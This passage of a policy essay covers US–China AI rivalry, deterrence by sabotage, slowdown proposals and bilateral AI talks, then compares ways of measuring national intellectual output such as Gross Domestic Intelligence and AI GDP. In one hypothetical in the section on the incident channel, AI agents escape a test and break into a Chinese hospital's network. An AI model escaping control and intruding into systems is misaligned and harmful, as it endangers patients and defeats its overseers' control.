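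Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas this kind of deterrence requires a state to strike first based on an estimate. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could estimate only very roughly how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign spy agency would probably know less. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also warned in 2025 that such attacks could escalate into a wider war.

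Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage whether or not anyone adopts the doctrine, and that states can make their red lines clearer over time. That is a good reason for governments to discuss red lines now, but it doesn't solve the problem of a software breakthrough, which could happen inside a data centre without changing how it looks from outside.

Mueller and his RAND colleague David Frelinger have since proposed a "rideout" strategy. JPMorganChase summarises it as reducing the risk that a rival attacks to stop American progress, and limiting the harm if the rival gains a military advantage from AI. A country has less reason to attack the one ahead of it if it expects to survive losing the race.

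The three people who proposed deterrence by sabotage have different interests. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has invested in AI and military drones, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI while it was selling services to the Pentagon.

### Slowing down without falling behind

Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead partly so that they can slow down. Kumari (2026) describes his three steps in *AI slow down*: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democracies, and then worldwide coordination. Until coordination is worldwide, Amodei says, American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead. With a seven-month lead, they could spend 19 months on work that would otherwise take 12, but by then China would have caught up.

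The US could slow AI development for longer if that slowed China too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that it would, because the American models that Chinese companies could draw on would be less capable. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be, but if every two months of American delay also delayed China by one month, a seven-month US lead would last for 14 months of delay.

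Parrack argues that the United States would lose little by slowing down because it would keep its advantage in compute. He considers the objection that China could pool its chips while the United States might not. If five American companies shared a nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much compute as a single Chinese project. He also considers what would happen if export controls failed or the United States lost its lead by accident.

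Trump rejects calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing has a different reason to be suspicious, since an agreement to slow down now could keep American companies ahead. Those companies would also benefit commercially if the agreement bound competitors trying to catch up. But more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July asking the American government to prepare for slowing automated AI research through international coordination, and many of them would presumably make more money without a slowdown.

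IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the talks with China to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways of checking that both sides follow them. Checking would be difficult because a satellite can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

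So far, the United States and China have discussed narrower questions than how fast to develop AI. JPMorganChase traces official talks to a November 2023 summit between Biden and Xi Jinping. The two leaders later agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In February 2026, both countries attended a conference on military AI but refused to sign its 20 principles.

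China announced a new AI dialogue after Trump visited Beijing in May. In September the US and China agreed on a channel to warn each other about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also said they would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

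Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. According to the Chinese state news agency's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account defines a major military action or explains how one side could check what the other does.

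On the same day, Trump told other leaders at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for international cooperation and open-source AI, which suits a country with strong open-weight models and too few chips. The new American chip rule also took effect that day, and China had already threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

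The incident channel could be useful even if the two governments agree on little else. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network. Without the channel, Chinese officials might take the break-in for an attack. With it, American officials could tell Beijing within an hour that it was an accident, but only if the company had noticed the escape and told them.

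## How to measure a country's intellectual output

Governments argue about who leads in AI, but there is no agreed measure of how much reasoning each country produces. The usual substitutes are research spending and the numbers of papers, citations, patents and researchers. These worked fairly well while people did nearly all the reasoning, because a paper or patent normally took someone months of work. AI weakens the link between each of these measures and the amount of reasoning a country produces.

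### Papers and citations

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They built a program that recognises the word patterns of AI-written text and took an author's first flagged abstract as the point when she adopted AI. They then compared her output before and after that point with that of similar authors who hadn't adopted AI. Adopters posted 36% more papers on a site for mathematics, physics and computer science, 53% more on a biology site and 60% more on a social science site.

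AI may not have caused all of that increase. An author who writes more papers gives the program more chances to flag one, so a productive year can look like an effect of adopting AI. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which covers 1.1 million papers, found more signs of AI use among first authors who post preprints more often, but those authors may have been prolific before they used AI.

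The gains also differed between groups, which matters more for comparing countries. On the mathematics, physics and computer science site, output rose by 43% among adopters with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 24% among those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Suppose an Asian country and an English-speaking one each produced 1,000 papers a year, and then every author adopted AI and gained as much as these groups did. The first country would publish 1,430 papers and the second 1,240. The Asian country would appear to be 15% ahead, although the main change might be that its scientists no longer struggle to write in English. Some of the extra papers would presumably contain good research that scientists previously had no time to write up.

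Statisticians could try to correct the counts for quality, but complex prose no longer works as a signal of it. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

Citations can also rise without research improving. Adopters cited newer and slightly less famous work than before, so a country's citations could rise because AI search tools had begun to find its papers. Reference lists are also getting longer. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* that the average reference list in computer science grew from 682 words in 2015 to 1,261 in 2025. Much of that growth came before ChatGPT, but more papers with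 longer reference lists mean more citations for everybody.

So far, the distortion of national totals seems moderate. Bekkerman and colleagues analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends in vocabulary, structure and choice of topic continued as before. But the number of papers in computer science and physics grew faster after 2022. Output in health and life sciences jumped in 2023, though Bekkerman and colleagues think this was mostly a recovery from the pandemic.

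Both studies cover years in which AI mainly helped people write. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, equal to almost 3% of the mathematics papers in an average year of Bekkerman and colleagues' data. If several companies did this every month, a count of papers would mostly measure how much those companies chose to publish.

### Patents, spending and headcounts

Patent offices in the United States, Britain and Europe accept only humans as inventors. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested the rule by naming his AI system DABUS as the inventor of a food container and a flashing light. An American appeals court ruled against him in 2022, as did Britain's Supreme Court in 2023. South Africa registered one of his patents, but its patent office doesn't examine whether applications deserve protection. Under guidance the US Patent and Trademark Office issued in November 2025,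 AI is a tool, like laboratory equipment, and the test is whether a person conceived the invention.

Patent records can't show AI's share of invention, because American law requires every valid patent to have a human inventor. A chemist who asks a model for a compound and receives a complete answer may not have conceived anything she can patent, so she has a reason to describe the idea as her own. Others may be unable to tell that it wasn't. Patent counts also leave out mathematics, where AI has done its most impressive work so far, because nobody can patent a theorem.

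Research spending can fall while research improves. If a laboratory replaces $1 million of analysts' time with $50,000 of AI, its spending makes it appear to do 95% less research of that kind. The number of researchers has the same problem, because a country's output could double without hiring any more of them. That number may become more useful as a measure of how many people in the country can check what AI produces.

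### Gross Domestic Intelligence

Several people have proposed measuring AI's capacity directly. Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, a policy essay by Stanford researchers from November 2025, define Gross Domestic Intelligence (GDI) as:

GDI = intelligence per watt × min(power available, power the chips can draw)

Intelligence per watt is the share of questions a model answers correctly, divided by the power its chip uses while answering. Power available is the electricity a country can deliver to AI chips, which depends on its grid as well as its power stations. The last term is the power all the country's AI chips would use at full capacity. The formula uses the smaller of the two ("min") because AI needs both chips and power.

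Here are two invented countries. A is short of power and B is short of chips.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence per gigawatt | 4 units | 3 units |
| Power available | 6 GW | 20 GW |
| Power the chips can draw | 10 GW | 5 GW |
| GDI | 24 | 15 |
| GDI after adding 2 GW of power | 32 | 15 |
| GDI after adding 2 GW of chips | 24 | 21 |

The two countries should also buy different chips. B has spare electricity, so it gains even from inefficient chips. Adding 5 GW of chips half as efficient as its current ones would raise its GDI from 15 to 22.5. A would gain nothing by adding such chips and should instead replace its old chips with more efficient ones.

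Dunnmon and colleagues think the United States resembles A and China resembles B. According to a count they cite, developers cancelled $18 billion of American data-centre projects after local opposition and delayed another $46 billion. They propose running easy questions on the 70 to 80 million American computers that already contain AI chips. They estimate that this would add 30–40% to the country's inference capacity and raise GDI two- to fourfold for simple questions, without new data centres.

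A national total can hide local mismatches between chips and power. If one region has 3 GW of chips and 1 GW of power, and another has 1 GW of chips and 3 GW of power, the formula gives the country 4 GW of working chips. Unless somebody moves the chips or builds a transmission line, only 2 GW of them can run.

### Why easy answers dominate GDI

The evidence on intelligence per watt comes from *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study by several of the same people. They gave about a million questions to more than 20 models small enough to run on a personal computer. For 88.7% of the questions, at least one model gave a good answer. Each test was one question and one answer. About half the questions came from real ChatGPT conversations, and 47% of those concerned arts, entertainment, sport and the media. An answer to one of the ChatGPT questions counted as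 good if an AI judge rated it at least as highly as a larger model's answer.

GDI counts every question equally, so many easy answers can outweigh a hard one that matters far more. Suppose a small model answers 90% of a country's questions, and a large one answers 95% but uses ten times the power. The small model's intelligence per watt is more than nine times as high. A government that wanted to maximise GDI would run only the small model, and the 5% of questions that only the large model can answer would go unanswered however many copies it ran.

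Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, but the best small models' success rate on the hardest reasoning problems rose only from 3.3% to 4.7%. The second increase is small partly because Saad-Falcon and colleagues put a problem in the hardest group if the leading models of August 2025 couldn't solve it. Even so, intelligence per watt can increase fivefold with almost no progress on hard problems.

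Saad-Falcon and colleagues later added what they call a sanity check, a small test of 245 longer tasks in which models use tools and work through several steps. On one set of tasks, a model that succeeded 16.4% of the time had the same intelligence per watt as one that succeeded 8.6% of the time, because the weaker model used about half the power. The stronger model would be worth much more to a country if its extra successes were the only ones that a specialist couldn't have managed alone.

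The formula also leaves out speed. In one comparison, an iPhone took 37 seconds per question, while a workstation chip running the same small model took 2.5 seconds and was right more often. Yet the phone's reported intelligence per watt was almost seven times as high. (Dividing each device's listed accuracy by its listed power makes the phone's figure about 20 times as high, so one of the published figures may be wrong.) Dunnmon and colleagues say that comparisons should hold response time fixed, but it is simpler to use the study's other measure, intelligence per joule, which accounts for the energy each answer takes. Multiplying that by a country's usable power gives correct answers per second. On this measure, the phone scores only about a third higher than the workstation chip.

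Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley use the term GDI more loosely. The Ghana Report quotes them as expecting investors to assess "resources at the national level". DigitalToday describes these resources as access to chips, network equipment and data centres, while Moneywise adds specialised intellectual capital. Without a formula, nobody can decide how many chips make up for a shortage of specialists, so in practice such a ranking is a ranking by compute. The initials are also confusing, because economists already use GDI for gross domestic income.

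### Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP

GDI measures what a country's chips could do. Korinek and McKelvey instead try to measure what the American AI industry produces, which they call AI GDP. They imagine all the country's data centres and AI laboratories on an island that trades with the human economy. AI GDP is what the island produces minus what it buys from people.

Korinek and McKelvey start with the compute estimates described earlier and multiply the hours each type of chip ran by its rental price. This gives spending of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, which is growth by a factor of about 2.4 each year.

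Next they need a price index, because a dollar buys much more AI than it did a year earlier. They use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. They sort the models into tiers by ability and compare the lowest price in each tier from month to month. The price per token for a given ability fell about 35-fold a year. But the number of tokens per answer grew about 2.2-fold a year, so the price of an answer fell only about 16-fold a year.

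Output is spending divided by price. Spending on inference rose 2.42-fold and the price fell 16-fold, so output rose about 39-fold. This matches the paper's own result, but the result depends heavily on the price index. If the models' usefulness improved less than their test scores, and the price of a useful answer fell only fourfold, output rose about tenfold. The 16-fold fall is also calculated as if customers always switch to the cheapest model, so customers who stay with one developer don't get its full benefit.

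Korinek and McKelvey treat training as investment, much as official statistics already treat research and development. A trained model is a form of capital, like a machine, and it makes later inference more valuable. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two thirds a year, so they estimate that real investment in models grew about ninefold a year.

Finally, they add up the island's trade. They assume that companies sell AI services for 1.5 times the cost of the compute, and they subtract the electricity and labour that the island imports. The island also imports chips, but the same amount is added as investment, so the two entries cancel out.

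| Item | 2025, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| Data-centre labour | −0.4 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

That is less than 1% of American GDP, and Korinek and McKelvey compare it to the revenue of the country's passenger airlines. Adjusted for falling prices, however, AI GDP grew about 27-fold a year and reached $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, roughly the size of the American economy. Nobody would have paid $31 trillion for that output in 2023. People use so much AI now because it has become cheap, and much of the extra use is worth little more to them than its current price.

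Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all these improvements had passed straight into finished goods and services, they would have added about two percentage points to American growth in 2024 and four in 2025. They present this as an upper bound. Judging by the weak productivity figures, the true effect was probably far smaller.

They acknowledge that they had to assume a lot. Besides the even split between training and inference, they assumed stable profit margins and, as a first guess, set labour for AI services at 10% of inference spending. They also warn that test scores may not reflect economic value. The method has the advantage of including free services, which use chips but do not appear in companies' revenue. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research in his other posts.

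A less obvious weakness matters more for top-level reasoning. The index adds a new tier of ability only in the month after the tier's first model appears. This stops an expensive new model from looking like a price rise, but it also means that AI GDP at first counts a model's new abilities only by what customers pay for them. For example, the first model to prove a famous conjecture would add no more to AI GDP than any other model with the same sales.

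### Proposals for official statistics

*Counting AI*, an article from the American research institute Brookings, suggests how government statisticians could collect better data. Its quickest proposal is an AI Intensity Index. AI companies already record how many tokens each customer uses, so they could report anonymous totals by industry and region. Statisticians would then convert text, images and code into a common unit, the "normalized token equivalent".

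This would be a clear improvement on asking firms whether they use AI at all, which gives very different results depending on how statisticians count. In 2018 fewer than 6% of American firms regularly used AI, but the figure was 18% when researchers weighted firms by number of employees.

Like Microsoft's and Anthropic's usage data, the index would miss models that people run on their own machines. Somebody would also have to decide how many tokens from a small model equal one from a frontier model. Counting them equally would give the index the same flaw as GDI. Weighting tokens by price would help, but prices change every month, and a price difference can reflect a discount as easily as better reasoning.

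In the longer term, Brookings wants the national accounts to separate spending on AI chips and data centres from other investment, and to treat AI services as an input that firms buy, like legal advice. It proposes surveying workers about which tasks they do with AI, and using household accounts to record the unpaid work that AI saves, such as an hour of filling in forms. It would also subtract hidden costs, including greater exposure to cyberattacks and losses to writers and artists whose work companies used to train AI.

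This would show which industries depend on AI, but not whether an answer was right. Statisticians could do much of it soon, because the companies already have the data.

### A Kenyan laboratory, an American model and a Norwegian data centre

Brookings also proposes input-output tables that cover several countries, which would help measure AI services that cross borders. Suppose a Kenyan laboratory uses an American company's model to design a malaria drug. The model runs in a Norwegian-owned data centre in Norway. The laboratory pays the American company $90,000, and the company pays $60,000 of that to the data centre. The laboratory sells its results to a foundation for $200,000.

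| Way of counting | Example | Country credited |
|---|---|---|
| By location of the chips | GDI | Norway |
| By ownership of the model | A ranking of countries by their developers' models | United States |
| By location of the user | The AI Intensity Index | Kenya |
| By value added | Ordinary GDP | Kenya $110,000, Norway $60,000, United States $30,000 |

The GDP figures do not account for anything the data centre buys abroad. AI GDP is harder to assign to a country. Korinek and McKelvey start from the electricity that data centres use inside a country and multiply the cost of compute by 1.5. In Norway, their method would count the $60,000 of compute as $90,000 of AI services and credit all of it, less electricity and labour, to Norway, even though the American company keeps $30,000. In the United States, it would not count this sale at all.

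The older measures would mostly credit Kenya. Any papers or patents by the laboratory's scientists would list Kenyan addresses, and the $90,000 would probably appear in Kenya's research spending. Some of this would be evidence of the country's scientific strength, but the laboratory might struggle to produce a second drug if Washington blocked access to the model, as it did with Fable 5.

A multi-country table would show that Kenya buys AI services from the United States, which in turn buys computing from Norway. This is useful for taxes and trade policy, but it wouldn't show who can stop the work, because a party that receives only $30,000 of the revenue can have complete control over access. Governments should therefore publish separate figures for location, ownership and use instead of combining them in one ranking. Norway would rank high by location and low by ownership, which describes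 its position better than an average would.

### What a better measure would need

None of these measures covers peak, volume and weight together.

| Measure | Peak | Volume | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and citations | Some evidence, often years later | Counts texts, whoever wrote them | Influence on other researchers only |
| Patents | Some evidence, outside pure science | Hides AI's share | Almost none |
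| Research spending and headcounts | None | Human effort and its cost | None |
| GDI | None | Capacity, mainly for easy questions | None |
| AI GDP | Very little | A rough estimate of output | None |
| AI Intensity Index | None | Actual use | Shows where to look |

To measure top-level reasoning, statisticians would have to give difficult results more weight, and weighting them by the time a specialist would have needed isn't enough. Suppose one country's models answer a million questions that would each have taken a specialist five minutes, while another country's models solve 20 problems that would each have taken a year, or 2,000 hours. Measured by specialist time, the first country produced about 83,000 hours of work and the second only 40,000. If the measure instead counts problems that fewer than 100 people in the world could have solved, the first country scores zero and the second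 scores 20.

Specialists would have to judge a problem's difficulty before they saw a solution, since problems often look easy afterwards. Thomas Bloom did this when he chose 68 open conjectures for Epoch's test. This is harder in ordinary research, where people don't usually write down a problem and its difficulty before they start. Grant applications might help, because they describe problems in advance and referees have already assessed them.

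The measure should also count only results that somebody has checked, for example with a Lean proof in mathematics or an independent experiment in biology. Checking takes time, so the first figures would be too low and statisticians would revise them later, as they already do with GDP. After OpenAI's October release, such a count would have started at about a third of the 372 solved problems and risen as more proofs passed checking. AI companies would also have to report failed attempts.

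Nobody could check every important AI-assisted result, but a statistics office could afford to check a random sample. If it picked 500 a year and each took a specialist two weeks to check, the work would occupy about 20 people full-time. At $200,000 each, they would cost $4 million a year. Finding specialists in every field would be harder than paying them, and small countries would have to share them.

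To measure how much AI's reasoning influences a country's decisions, a statistics office could pick a few hundred drug approvals, court rulings and budget choices each year and ask the officials responsible how much each one relied on a model's answer. They might understate their reliance on AI, so the office could compare their answers with what happens in the same departments when a model goes offline for a day.
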